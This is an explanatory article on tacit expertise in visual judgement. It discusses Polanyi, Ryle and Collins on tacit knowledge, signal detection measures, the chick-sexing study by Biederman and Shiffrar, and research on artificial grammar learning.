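# Tacit expertise in visual judgement: how trained people notice errors they cannot explain, and who can check machine-generated design

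## Knowing that something is wrong and knowing why

Tacit expertise in visual judgement is the ability of trained people to see that an image, layout or pattern is wrong without being able to say why. It is a form of what philosophers call tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do or judge but cannot fully put into words. A graphic designer who winces at a page has it, as does a doctor who distrusts an X-ray. What such people can do beyond that first reaction matters whenever somebody has to check a piece of work, and it matters more now that programs generate posters and screens for people with no design training.

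A designer might look at a concert poster for about a second and reject it. When a colleague asks what is wrong, the designer can only say "it's off". She then moves the line with the date up a few millimetres, looks again, and sends the poster to the printer.

Her refusal is detection, a judgement that something is wrong, whether or not she can say where or why. Localisation would be pointing to the date line as the error's location. Explanation would be stating the feature or rule that makes the poster wrong. Perhaps the date sat closer to the sponsor's logo than to the name of the venue, so viewers grouped it with the logo. Repair would be correcting the poster.

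Noticing a fault, locating it, explaining it and fixing it are separate steps, and each can occur without the next. A person may be sure that a page is wrong but unable to say where, which also happens to radiologists. A client who points to the date on a poster has located the fault but may not know which rule it breaks. A critic can state the rule and still fail to fix the poster, because every position that separates the date from the logo makes it overlap the photograph.

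People do not always go through them in that order, either. The designer repaired the poster without explaining anything, and possibly without localising anything. If she can tell a good poster from a bad one, she can nudge one element after another until the bad feeling stops. This takes a minute with five elements on a sheet, but would take all week with two hundred on a web page. Her satisfaction at the end is only a second act of detection by the same person, and she may be wrong both times. If she tells the client next morning that the date "needed room to breathe", she is giving a rationale, a reason stated for a choice, which may or may not be what led her to make the change.

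### Attending from the clues to the whole

The best-known account of why people cannot always explain how they know something comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension*, he started from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell". His regular example was that we can pick out the face of someone we know among a million others, but usually cannot say how.

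Polanyi set out the mechanism in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), drawing it from ordinary perception. Someone who looks at a finger through a pinhole in a sheet of paper and moves the finger back and forth sees it swell as it comes nearer. Without the paper, the finger seems to stay the same size. The paper hides the surroundings, so they must help keep the finger's apparent size steady, even though the viewer isn't looking at them. Polanyi calls the viewer's awareness of the surroundings subsidiary and the awareness of the finger focal. In his terms, we attend *from* the clues (the proximal term) *to* the thing they jointly make up (the distal term). We can report what we attend to, but Polanyi wrote elsewhere that we are uncertain or entirely ignorant about the things we merely rely on.

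Polanyi distinguishes two sorts of clue. Some are subliminal, such as the contraction of the eye muscles, and nobody can experience them directly. Others are marginal, meaning that the viewer sees them from the corner of her eye and could look straight at them. The gap between the date and the logo is a marginal clue. The designer relied on the gap while looking at the poster, but anyone with a ruler could have measured it. So on Polanyi's account, a person making a visual judgement is not looking at the reason for it, but may still be able to find that reason.

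Polanyi thought that people lose something when they focus on details they normally rely on without noticing. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can paralyse himself, and a word loses its meaning when someone repeats it while attending to the movements of tongue and lips. But he added that the loss is hardly ever complete, and that alternating between the details and the whole can enrich a person's understanding. People in a design critique are presumably attempting this when they stare at one margin and then step back to see the whole sheet.

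Polanyi is less cautious about teaching. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out true shapes in an X-ray of a lung, and students of botany or geology learn their specimens in practical classes. He claims that what this training passes on "cannot be put into words, nor even conveyed by pictures", and that students have to discover it through their own effort. He supports this with examples rather than measurements. The experiment he cites, by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, supports a narrower claim. They briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when questioned they could not identify which ones they were. By Polanyi's account, another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the finding in 1956 but accepted it in 1960. The experiment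 is good evidence that a person can react correctly to a feature without being able to name it, but not that the feature cannot be named, since the experimenters had a list of the syllables.

### Knowing how and knowing that

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) argued against the doctrine that doing something intelligently means first considering a true proposition about how to act and then acting on it. His main argument is that this leads to a regress. Considering a proposition is itself something people do intelligently or stupidly, so if every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of considering, no intelligent act could ever begin.

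He adds an example from chess. A strong player tells a weak one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The weak player memorises them all but may still play badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another maxim about when to use the others would not solve this, because he would also have to see when and how to apply that one. A design student could likewise recite everything about spacing and grouping, and so be able to explain what is wrong with the concert poster, without noticing that anything is wrong.

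For Ryle, the designer can be fully skilled without being able to explain her judgement. Stating principles is a separate performance that requires abilities to abstract, express and impress, which a good practitioner may lack. People extract principles from existing practice, and learners find them useful as "banisters for toddlers". Ryle also describes someone detecting an error in reasoning without locating it, as when a man has a correct hunch that his own argument is invalid but cannot find the fallacy. But he held that one can always state the reasons for a skilled person's success "in principle, if not in practice". He rejected as a shuffle the idea that the expert knows the rules "implicitly", because a person could have that implicit knowledge and still apply it foolishly. Here he differs from Polanyi, who explains the skill by clues working in the background.

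Philosophers largely accepted Ryle's distinction for half a century. Then Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argued that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. On this view, knowing how to swim means knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. The regress does not worry defenders of the view, because people use facts without stopping to contemplate them. In Carl Ginet's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes automatically, which shows they know that this is how the door opens.

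The harder objection concerns a learner at the poolside. An instructor points at a swimmer and tells her, truly, that this is a way in which she could swim too. She believes it and so knows the fact, but she may still drown if someone throws her in. Stanley and Williamson's side answers that she knows the fact only by observation, whereas a swimmer grasps the same fact under a "practical mode of presentation". Critics find this obscure. John Koethe suspected that it reintroduces the old idea of know-how under another name, and Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, held that Stanley and Williamson had given no reason to take their proposal seriously. Carlotta Pavese later tried to make the notion respectable by modelling it on a computer program, so that representing a task practically means breaking it down into steps that one can already carry out. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*,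 describes the original proposal as still "highly contested".

This dispute matters much less for visual judgement than its intensity suggests. If Stanley and Williamson are right, the designer knows a fact, roughly that *this* is a way to place the date, and she can express it by pointing to the finished poster. She can know this without having a description of it. Both sides also accept that a learner can hear a fact from an instructor and still be unable to act on it. In *Skill*, Stanley and Williamson (2017) add that knowledge can depend on skill. For example, a taster who identifies a glass as Bordeaux knows what it is through his skill at tasting. This account closely fits the detection of errors, because "This poster is wrong" states a fact that the designer knows, if she knows it at all, through a skill.

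### Three meanings of "cannot be verbalised"

Polanyi's slogan is ambiguous, as *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out. Does "more than we can tell" mean more than we can tell at any one particular time, or more than we can ever tell? There is also a third possibility, which Polanyi's own bicycle brings in. So people who call a skill impossible to verbalise may be making any of these claims:

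- This person cannot say it now. The designer has no words for what is wrong with the poster, though she might find them after lunch, or a colleague might find them for her.
- Nobody could say it. No description, however long and whoever wrote it, would capture what the expert responds to.
- Someone can say it, but hearing it does not give the listener the skill. Polanyi supplies the rule for staying upright on a bicycle: steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance, r ∼ v²/α. The rule is perfectly explicit and, to someone wobbling down a lane, useless.

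Different evidence would refute each claim. An expert refutes the claim that she cannot now give her reason by giving it. The claim that nobody could give it is refuted if one person writes down a rule that sorts the cases as the expert does. Testing the claim that hearing the rule does not confer the skill requires an experiment in which novices read the rule and then take the same test as the experts. Somebody has tried this with chick sexing, a skill writers have long called inexplicable. Polanyi moves among these claims without marking the change. He writes that we "usually" cannot tell how we recognise faces, that words and pictures both fail for the specimen classes, and that the formula for riding a bicycle is "ineffectual" unless the rider knows it tacitly. Ryle's chess pupil supports only the claim about hearing a rule, and his remark that reasons can be stated in principle counts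 against the claim that nobody could state them.

The sociologist Harry Collins made a similar division by asking what stops people from telling others what they know. In his early work, he followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. He found that no scientist succeeded from written sources alone; every success needed personal contact with someone who already had a working laser. Yet some of what they learned from these contacts was ordinary information. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins calls this relational tacit knowledge, which is tacit "for no deep reason". People keep secrets, or the expert does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, depends on what human bodies and brains can do. Collective tacit knowledge depends on living in a society and sharing its sense of what is acceptable.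 Collins thinks that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee". He gives the example of a master baker, much of whose work machines can take over, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable.

Collins's three kinds of knowledge roughly match the three claims. Relational knowledge is mostly what this person has not said yet, and better questions can draw it out. Somatic knowledge is the kind for which hearing the rule helps the listener least. Only collective knowledge gives real support to the idea that nobody could say it, and even there Collins leaves open that some future genius may explain the social. The match is imperfect because Collins classifies knowledge as something that passes between people, whatever it is like to have it. He once remarked that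 since a robot might ride by Polanyi's formula, cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that a robot's success elsewhere should not alter what a human cyclist knows or how she knows it. The objection is sound, and it is a reason to separate whether anyone can write the rule from what a given person can say or learn from it.

Collins observes that the three kinds of tacit knowledge mostly occur together and feel the same to the person who has them. The designer could have told her colleague the distance between the date and the logo, had she thought to look. Her sense of how large a misplacement a concert poster can bear before it counts as a mistake is much more like the baker's tolerance. When she says "I can't explain it", she may be referring to either kind of knowledge or both, and she can't tell which from how it feels.

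### Perceptual learning, and how to measure detection

Designers learn to notice faults through a process psychologists call perceptual learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* quotes Eleanor Gibson's 1963 definition, "any relatively permanent and consistent change in the perception of a stimulus array" after practice or experience with it. Connolly and Prettyman (2024), who revised the entry, borrow William James's example of a drinker who comes to taste the difference between the upper and lower halves of a bottle of a particular wine. They add that the change has to be in the perception itself. A student who has learnt to measure gaps with a ruler and work out that a layout is faulty has learnt an inference instead.

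The practice also has to carry over to new cases to be of much use. Gibson's examples, which include chick sexing and reading X-rays, involve items the learner has never seen before. Perceptual expertise is the ability, gained through this kind of practice, to tell apart things in one domain that look alike to untrained people.

To find out whether someone has it, counting the errors she catches is not enough. A reviewer who rejects every poster catches every faulty one. Researchers therefore record two numbers. The hit rate is the share of faulty posters that the reviewer calls faulty, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound posters that she also calls faulty. From these they compute sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", by a formula that the University of Birmingham gives in its introduction to the method:

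d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about +0.5 and 31% becomes about −0.5. A reviewer with 69% hits and 31% false alarms has a d′ of 0.5 − (−0.5), or about 1. If half the posters are faulty, she is right 69% of the time. Guessing would make her right 50% of the time, which is chance level and corresponds to a d′ of zero.

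The formula is based on a model in which every poster gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. The impression is stronger on average for faulty posters, but it varies, so the bell curves for faulty and sound posters overlap. She sets a threshold and rejects any poster that exceeds it. McMaster University explains d′ as the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Moving the threshold does not change that distance. If she becomes stricter and rejects 84% of the faulty posters and 50% of the sound ones, she catches more errors, but her d′ is still about 1 because she is no better at telling the two apart. A reviewer with 90% hits and 90% false alarms cannot tell them apart at all, although the hit rate looks impressive by itself.

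Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) write in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that signal detection theory suits any area of psychology in which people must tell two types of stimuli apart. Using it to test a reviewer requires knowing which items are faulty from a source other than that reviewer's opinion. The sex of a chick or the presence of a tumour eventually becomes clear. On a poster, a ruler can settle some questions, such as whether two lines of text align, but the rest can be checked only against the judgement of other designers.

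## Chick sexing: a skill called inexplicable and a one-minute instruction

Egg producers have no use for male chicks, which eat feed and crowd the females but lay no eggs. Hatcheries treat the males as defects, and workers called chick sexers pick them out on the day they hatch, about a month before they grow combs. Philosophers often cite chick sexers as experts who cannot say how they know. Two psychologists turned the skill into a written rule and tested it on novices.

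*Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) describes how a sexer takes a chick a few hours old from a tray of a hundred, squeezes out its droppings, and uses both thumbs and a forefinger to turn the vent, the opening under its tail, inside out. This exposes a bump about the size of a pinhead, called the bead. The sexer looks at it for about half a second, under magnification and a 200-watt bulb, then drops the chick in the female tray on the right or the male tray on the left. Five professionals with an average of 24 years in the job told the psychologists that at their best they got 99.4% of birds right, at 960 birds an hour. The sexers reported these figures themselves, but they had good reason to know them, because their pay depended on accuracy and the trade kept careful records.

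### Learning on live birds

None of the five remembered seeing a simple diagram or even a photograph of the bead. They learned by sexing live chicks while experts checked their answers. They took 2.4 months on average to reach 95% accuracy, and generally less than a year to reach their best. Learning all the rare "types" of bead took several more years. One sexer counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard there were over a thousand.

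Sexers found out about their mistakes quickly. When they disagreed about a doubtful bird, they cut it open on the spot and looked at its sex organs. In the 1960s one hatchery paid a cent for every correct answer and charged 35 cents for every error, so a sexer who got 99 of 100 birds right earned 64 cents, and one who got 97 right owed the hatchery 8 cents. Sexers could also hide possible mistakes by calling ambiguous birds male. In signal detection terms, this moves the threshold without improving sensitivity, so fewer males end up among the hens but more females end up among the rejects.

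The lack of diagrams was specific to these five people's training. Researchers in Japan had worked out the vent method in the mid-1920s. According to Oregon State University's *sexing chicks*, an early trainee named Kojima found so many misleading bumps on female chicks that he examined 20,000 chicks and drew up a guide to the bumps' forms and colours. When the method reached Canada, Beeson advised poultry farmers in *Chick Sexing* (1934) to study live chicks with an illustrated textbook beside them. After two weeks of occasional practice, he was right about 80% of the time, and he explained that roughly 80 birds in 100 are easy to sex. A New Zealand newspaper article, *Day-Old Pullets*, put the share of difficult chicks at about 15%.

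Other beginners did equally well. *Learning to Sex Chicks* (Forsyth, 1934) describes a four-day class that Forsyth taught to fifteen people, after which six were 90 to 95% accurate and the rest at least 80%. According to Canadian Poultry Magazine's *Chick Sexing News* (1934), students on a two-week course averaged about 80%. Their tests used only 25 chicks each, and one student scored 92%, 72% and 80%. Forsyth was setting up more schools and the magazine was promoting the new trade, so both may have overstated the results. Still, in all these reports ordinary people reached about 80% accuracy within days or weeks, and the long apprenticeship is spent learning to sex the remaining fifth of the birds.

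People still found the skill uncanny. Beeson's correspondents asked whether it took "an extra sense" that only a few Japanese possessed. He answered that "there is no mystery to it", and that he managed with large hands. Densho Encyclopedia's *Chick sexing* recounts that the scholar Eiichiro Azuma argues many Japanese Americans accepted racial stereotypes to market their skill. Their leaders used the supposed small hands and discipline of the Japanese to keep control of the industry.

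### How two outsiders found the rule

For almost twenty years, Biederman had tried from time to time to work out how male chicks' beads differed from females'. He was using 18 photographs that Eleanor Gibson's textbook on perceptual learning had reproduced from a 1941 article by T. H. Canfield. Nearly all the psychologists he asked had also failed to find the difference. Then a newspaper profile led him to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years.

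Carlson let the psychologists interview him and watch him sort several hundred birds. They gave him the 18 photographs and asked him to circle the part that mattered in each. Using his circles, they saw that the male's bead bulges outwards, while the female's is flat or curves inwards. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy". When Biederman and Shiffrar showed Carlson a sketch of the shapes, he agreed that the shapes distinguished males from females.

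So the expert, Carlson, showed where to look, and the outsiders supplied much of the explanation. Carlson could mark the spot on every photograph, and he called one bead "rare" and another "typical flat" without prompting. But he seems not to have stated the contour as a general rule before someone drew it for him.

The psychologists think this contour is easy to use once someone points it out, because a bulge looks like a bulge from almost any angle. Apparent length and degree of curvature vary with the viewer's position, and people judge them slowly and badly. Biederman and Shiffrar give a second example from military training, with drawings of seven tanks that look much alike. A reader can sort all seven after learning that the Warsaw Pact models have turrets with a completely rounded rear.

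### What a minute of reading did

To test the rule, Biederman and Shiffrar showed Canfield's photographs to 36 students and staff at two universities, none of whom claimed to know anything about chick sexing. They told these novices that half the chicks were male and asked them to sort the photographs by intuition. The half of the group at Santa Cruz then spent about a minute reading a single page of instructions, while the half at Buffalo received none. The instructions were to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look for a swelling between the ends of the lobes or just above. A swelling as round as a ball or a watermelon meant a male, and one that was flattish, or pointed like an upside-down pine tree, meant a female. Both groups then sorted the photographs again in a new order, without being told which of their first answers were right.

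The instructed group's accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. The uninstructed group's fell from 59.0% to 54.1%, so a second look did not help by itself. Both groups had started somewhat above chance, probably because they assumed that any prominent bead meant a male. That assumption is partly right, but it led them to misjudge males with small beads and females with large ones.

The five professionals scored only 72% on the same photographs, although they get 99% right at work. This is partly because Canfield had assembled the pictures to illustrate rare and difficult beads. Two of his nine male pictures show types that made up 64% of the males in his sample, but all nine counted equally in the test. Biederman and Shiffrar therefore recalculated the scores, weighting each picture by how common its type is among real chicks.

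| | Every picture counts equally | Weighted by how common the type is |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Untrained people after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Five professional sexers | 72% | 84.1% |

To test whether the novices were now judging as sexers do, rather than just scoring higher, the psychologists compared which photographs each group got wrong. Before instruction, the novices' scores on the individual photographs correlated only .21 with the professionals' scores. Afterwards the correlation was .82, so the two groups tended to get the same pictures wrong. The novices' new scores correlated less with their own scores from before the instruction (.63) than with the professionals'. In one photograph, a female's bead points towards the camera and so looks convex, and all five professionals called that chick male, as anyone following the contour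 would. These results are good evidence that professionals rely on the contour when they judge photographs. The exact figure of .82 is less reliable, because it rests on 18 pictures and five experts, and when the psychologists split the experts into two groups, those groups' scores correlated only .57 with each other.

The instructed group judged still pictures and never touched a bird, so their results don't show that a minute's reading can make someone a chick sexer, let alone a better one than the professionals. Most of the professionals had misgivings about judging from pictures. When a live bird puzzles them, they press and release the tissue and watch the bead change shape, which probably makes a bulge easier to recognise. Biederman and Shiffrar guess that the still pictures explain most of the shortfall that remains after the weighting. Forsyth found that his beginners had to master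 the handling first, because the bead stayed hidden if they turned the vent out too little, and the intestine slid out and covered everything if they turned it too far.

The experiment also has two design weaknesses. The instructed and uninstructed groups came from different universities, so participants were not randomly assigned, although the groups' nearly equal initial scores make this less worrying. More seriously, the psychologists derived the rule from the same 18 photographs they used to test it, and they did not try it on new ones. The sexers' own use of "round" and "pointy" suggests that the rule would work on other photographs, but accuracy might be somewhat lower than 84%.

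Even the weighted 89.8% falls far short of what a hatchery wants. At 960 birds an hour, it would mean about 98 mistakes an hour, compared with about six for a professional at her best. Assuming the judges favour neither sex, the minute of reading raised the novices' sensitivity (d′) from about 0.5 to about 2, whereas a sexer who is right 99.4% of the time has a d′ of about 5.

Much of the remaining skill seems to lie in the rare types. The sexers said they both looked for the bead and matched types, and Biederman and Shiffrar think both descriptions are accurate. The contour is enough to sex ordinary birds. Where it does not show, the sexer recognises a particular type from details she would not use on common ones. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types, with the distinguishing features marked, could save learners years of waiting to see such birds, but they did not test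 this.

The claim that nobody could put the skill into words is therefore false for the common types. Instructions also helped people, at least with photographs, and far more than Polanyi's formula for balance helps a cyclist. It is still unknown whether a page of instructions could also help with the rare types.

### Knowing without reasons

Philosophers use the chick sexer to ask whether someone can know something without being able to say, even to herself, what justifies her belief. Internalists say she cannot, because a person who knows something must be aware of what justifies the belief, or be able to become aware of it by reflection. Externalists deny this, and many look instead to whether a reliable process produced the belief, one of the conditions listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology*.

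Star (2008), in *Moral Knowledge, Epistemic Externalism, and Intuitionism*, tells the usual story that sexers sort chicks with hardly an error and think they do it by sight, but actually do it by smell. When such a sexer correctly says "male", it is tempting to say that she knows the chick is male, because she was not right by luck, and that she is wrong only about how she knows.

Lewis (1996), in *Elusive knowledge*, likewise says that we can know the sex of a chicken from visual cues without knowing what the cues are, and concludes that knowledge does not always need justification. In his view, it needs evidence that eliminates every possibility of error except those we may properly ignore. An experience can do this whether or not we have words for it so, roughly, a sexer knows that a chick is male if a female would have looked different to her.

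Star is an externalist himself, but he thinks the example is weaker than it seems. Employers keep confirming that real sexers are almost always right, so a sexer who reflects on this can conclude that her verdict on the present chick is probably right too. An internalist can accept that justification. To remove it, Star imagines people who sort chicks in a factory and never hear how well they did. They could compare verdicts, but an internalist could not count their agreement as grounds for knowledge, because they might all be making the same mistake. Star prefers moral beliefs as an example for externalists, because nobody gets the kind of feedback on them that sexers get from a hatchery.

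The sexers in Biederman and Shiffrar's study support his view. They could judge their own reliability from their pay and from dissected birds, and they knew that they were looking at the bead. The story about smell does not fit them either, because the professionals never misjudged the most common types even in photographs. Star says that his argument does not depend on whether real sexers are like those in the story. A thought experiment can use invented experts, but then chick sexing is not evidence that such experts exist.

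The internalist's answer is also limited. A sexer's good record is a reason to trust her verdict on a bird, but she still doesn't know what makes the bird male. A hatchery needs only sorted trays and a count of the errors, but anyone training a new sexer would want that knowledge too. Designers can mostly check a poster only against one another's judgement, so they don't even have a count of errors and are closer to the people in Star's factory.

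### Whether the skill is unusual

Some sexers do report knowing a chick's sex without seeing any sign of it. Horsey, in *The art of chicken sexing*, quotes one who said, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." Horsey finds nothing peculiar in this, because everyone recognises chairs and tigers at once without being able to say which features they use. He thinks the real puzzle is why people learn to recognise chairs unaided but need training to sex chicks.

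His answer is that people can learn unconsciously which features go with which category, but only if they first attend to those features. He cites experiments by Jiang and Chun in which unconscious learning occurred only with such attention. Inborn tendencies direct attention to the right place in everyday things, but nothing directs it to a tiny bump inside a chick, and people farmed poultry for thousands of years without learning to use that bump. Once a teacher has shown learners where to look, they can learn through practice which features indicate each sex.

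Horsey also doubts that experts take in the chick as an indivisible whole, even if it feels that way to them. He compares them to skilled readers, who feel that they recognise whole words at a glance. But when Van Orden asked people whether a written word was a flower, they often accepted "rows", which sounds like "rose". They must have been turning the letters into sounds without noticing. Chick sexers may also be unaware of steps in their own perception, but Horsey has no comparable test of them.

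Biederman and Shiffrar's result fits what he says about attention, since their page of instructions covered little more than where to look and what shape to look for. It cannot show whether the rule later becomes unconscious, because the novices had read it only a minute before. The professionals' own reports do not fit well with the comparison to chairs. People can usually recognise a chair while talking, but four of the five professionals said that they could not talk or think of anything else while sexing a chick, although they could listen to music at work.

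Horsey's other comparison, with bird-watchers, may be closer. Bird-watchers can identify a distant bird by its "jizz", an overall look that they cannot break down into features. They are usually right, but they generally want objective confirmation. Horsey tells of a wader whose jizz none of them recognised. Many people gathered to see it, and when it finally landed near their hide, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail.

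## Artificial grammars: sensing a broken structure without knowing the rule

It is hard to find out what bird-watchers have learned, because nobody has a record of every bird they have looked at. Psychologists can avoid this problem by inventing a pattern and controlling how much of it people see. Arthur Reber, an American psychologist, began doing this with strings of letters in 1967 and coined the term "implicit learning" for what he found.

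In a typical experiment, people spend a few minutes copying or memorising strings such as MTTVRX and VXVT. The strings look arbitrary but follow an artificial grammar, a set of rules about which letters can follow which. The experimenter then tells people that there were rules and asks them to judge whether new strings follow them. Dienes and Scott, in *Measuring unconscious knowledge*, put the usual score at about 65%, and *Intact Implicit Learning in Schizophrenia* gives a range of 60 to 80% for most experiments. If people favour neither answer, 65% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.8, somewhat better than the novices did with chicks before they read the instructions.

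When the experimenter asks for the rules, people cannot give them. The rules can be put into words, because the experimenter wrote them. But people seem to sense that a string breaks a rule they cannot state, and psychologists have argued for decades about what these people know and whether they are aware of knowing it.

### Counting familiar pairs

Suppose that every lawful string consists of a T, any number of Ss (or none), an X and a V, in that order. A woman studies TXV, TSXV and TSSXV, and later sees TSVX. If she knew the rule, she could say that the V must come last, but she can also reject the string without knowing it. The strings she studied contain only five pairs of neighbouring letters: TX, XV, TS, SX and SS. TSVX looks odd because two of its three pairs, SV and VX, are new to her.

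She doesn't have to count the pairs deliberately, since a vague feeling of unfamiliarity would be enough. She would accept TSSSSXV, which is longer than anything she studied, because it has no new pairs and so wouldn't feel unfamiliar. An observer might conclude she had understood that S can repeat indefinitely.

Her mistakes would show otherwise. SXV is unlawful because it has no T, but she would accept it because both its pairs are familiar. Relying on familiar pairs could also mislead her when she tried to repair a string. In TSVX, the new pairs are near the end, where the error is, and swapping the last two letters fixes it. But if she crosses out the V instead, she gets TSX, which would no longer look wrong to her because both its pairs are familiar, even though it is still unlawful.

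### Rules or fragments

Reber believed that people unconsciously abstract the structure of the grammar. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, set out to show that people learn mostly fragments, especially pairs of letters. They used a grammar of five letters and tested 264 first-year psychology students in Paris.

In Perruchet and Pacteau's first experiment, some students spent ten minutes studying 20 whole strings, while others studied only a list of the letter pairs that made up those strings. Nobody could have worked out the full grammar from the list. The students who had studied whole strings did somewhat better on the test overall, partly because some unlawful strings began with a forbidden letter, and a list of pairs doesn't show which letters can come first. When the researchers excluded those strings, the students who had studied pairs scored 61.0% and those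 who had studied whole strings scored 59.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Equal scores don't prove that both groups used the same knowledge. The experimenters told the pairs group that half the test strings were made entirely of pairs from the list, in effect telling them to look for new pairs. The students who studied whole strings got no such hint and might have reached the same score in another way.

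The second experiment provides better evidence. Some students studied lawful strings, while control groups studied strings with the letters in random order. The test included two kinds of unlawful string. Some contained a pair of letters that never occurs in the grammar. Others contained only permitted pairs, but had one in the wrong place. For example, VRX is unlawful because no lawful string starts with VR, although VR and RX both occur in the lawful string MVRXR. Students who had studied lawful strings rejected strings with a forbidden pair 19.6 percentage points more often than they rejected lawful ones, but rejected strings with a misplaced pair only 7.0 points more often. For the control groups, these differences were close to zero.

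So people mostly missed the errors that someone relying on pairs would miss. They still did better than the controls on misplaced pairs, which means they had learned something about position. Most of what they learned about position seemed to concern the beginning of the string, although Perruchet and Pacteau call that analysis "suggestive at best".

Reber's strongest reply came from an experiment he had published with Lewis in 1977, in which people rearranged scrambled letters into strings that followed the grammar. The frequencies of letter pairs in their solutions had a correlation of .72 with those in the grammar as a whole, but only .04 with those in the strings they had studied. Reber concluded that they had learned the deep structure behind the examples.

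Perruchet and Pacteau suspected that the materials had produced this result. Letters that were rare in the studied strings were common in the scrambled ones, so people could hardly avoid making pairs that the studied strings lacked. Several of those pairs, such as TT and TV, were also easy to remember. *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge* describes a direct test in which people who had studied only letter pairs produced the same pattern of correlations. This greatly weakens Reber's reply, because these people had seen nothing from which they could abstract a deeper structure.

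Transfer experiments, in which the test uses the same grammar with different letters, are harder to explain by knowledge of letter pairs. If B, K, M and F replace T, S, X and V, the string TSSXV becomes BKKMF, and no pair from the studied strings appears in the test. People who still sort such strings better than chance seem to have learned something more abstract. Perruchet and Pacteau (1991), in *Implicit acquisition of abstract knowledge about artificial grammar*, accepted that people may really be abstracting, but thought they might do so during the test, while consciously working on the problem. Other researchers have since shown that knowledge of letter pairs and triples, combined with a suitable way of matching old letters to new ones, can produce higher transfer scores than people achieve.

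Knowledge of letter fragments has largely replaced unconscious rules as the explanation for how people perform on ordinary tests. *The formation of structurally relevant units in artificial grammar learning* calls the view that people process strings as chunks of a few letters "widely held".

### Whether people know what they are using

Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984), in *A case of syntactical learning and judgment*, argued that people's knowledge of fragments is conscious. Fifty students studied strings and then judged new ones, with 15 others as controls. For each string, they underlined the part they thought made it lawful or crossed out the part they thought made it unlawful. The psychologists turned each student's marks into a set of rules, which predicted the judgements "without significant residual", so no unconscious grammar was needed to explain them. They thought each student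 had a "correlated grammar", a collection of narrow, conscious and often faulty rules that agreed with the real grammar enough for the student to beat chance.

The students located errors without explaining them. As Perruchet and Pacteau point out, someone who crosses out the T in MVRTR may think that T is never allowed, or not in fourth place, or not after an R, and the mark does not show which. Because she has to mark something, the same vague feeling that made her reject the string may also draw her to one part of it. People can also sincerely give reasons that played no part in their choices.

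Reber and two colleagues criticised the method in 1985. Dulany, Carlson and Dewey replied in *On Consciousness in Syntactic Learning and Judgment* (1985) that researchers should assess awareness at the moment of judgement rather than rely on later recall. This is a good answer to the worry about forgetting, but it doesn't address the problem with the pencil.

The psychologists David Shanks and Mark St. John later set two conditions for a test of awareness. It must cover the information that people actually used, and it must be sensitive enough to detect all the relevant knowledge they are conscious of. Asking people to state the grammar fails the first condition if they relied on letter pairs. An open question such as "How did you decide?" may fail the second, because people tend to leave out whatever they are unsure about.

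The third experiment by Perruchet and Pacteau comes closer to meeting both. After studying whole strings, 58 students saw all 25 possible pairs of the five letters and rated how sure they were that each had appeared. On a six-point scale, their ratings averaged 4.4 for pairs that had appeared and 3.3 for pairs that had not. The psychologists then calculated how these students would have sorted strings if they had rejected every string containing a pair they didn't recognise. The result was close to how students had actually performed in the earlier experiments. For the strings from the second experiment, for example, the calculated gap between the rejection rates for strings with a forbidden pair and for lawful strings was 18.5 points, and the actual gap was 19.6.

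The match is impressive but not decisive. Perruchet and Pacteau had to choose what rating counted as "not recognised", and they adjusted it so that the calculation rejected about as many strings as students did. They also compared different groups of people, so the match holds for averages, not for individual students.

Reber conceded that recognition was in principle a better test than the usual one, in which researchers "mainly browbeat their subjects into telling what they know". But Perruchet and Pacteau acknowledge that a pair can feel familiar simply because it is easy to take in, even if the person doesn't remember seeing it. She would then pass the test of awareness using the kind of knowledge it is meant to exclude. Meulemans and Van der Linden, in *Artificial grammar learning amnesia*, think results like these often stay ambiguous because no task draws on only one mental process.

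Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, found that people's judgements of isolated parts of strings were enough to account for how they sorted whole ones. This again supports the fragment view, but it does not settle whether those people were aware of the fragments. Awareness is hard to measure because open questions are likely to understate it and forced choices are likely to overstate it.

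### Judgement knowledge and structural knowledge

Reber once urged Zoltan Dienes to distinguish "knowing that we know" from "knowing what we know", and Dienes and Scott built this distinction into their experiments. They define judgement knowledge as knowledge that a particular string is lawful or unlawful, and structural knowledge as whatever the person has learned about the strings that leads to that judgement, whether rules, fragments or something else. Either can be conscious or unconscious. An English speaker can consciously know that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing why. Similarly, a designer who says that a poster is "off" has conscious judgement knowledge, but her structural knowledge may be unconscious.

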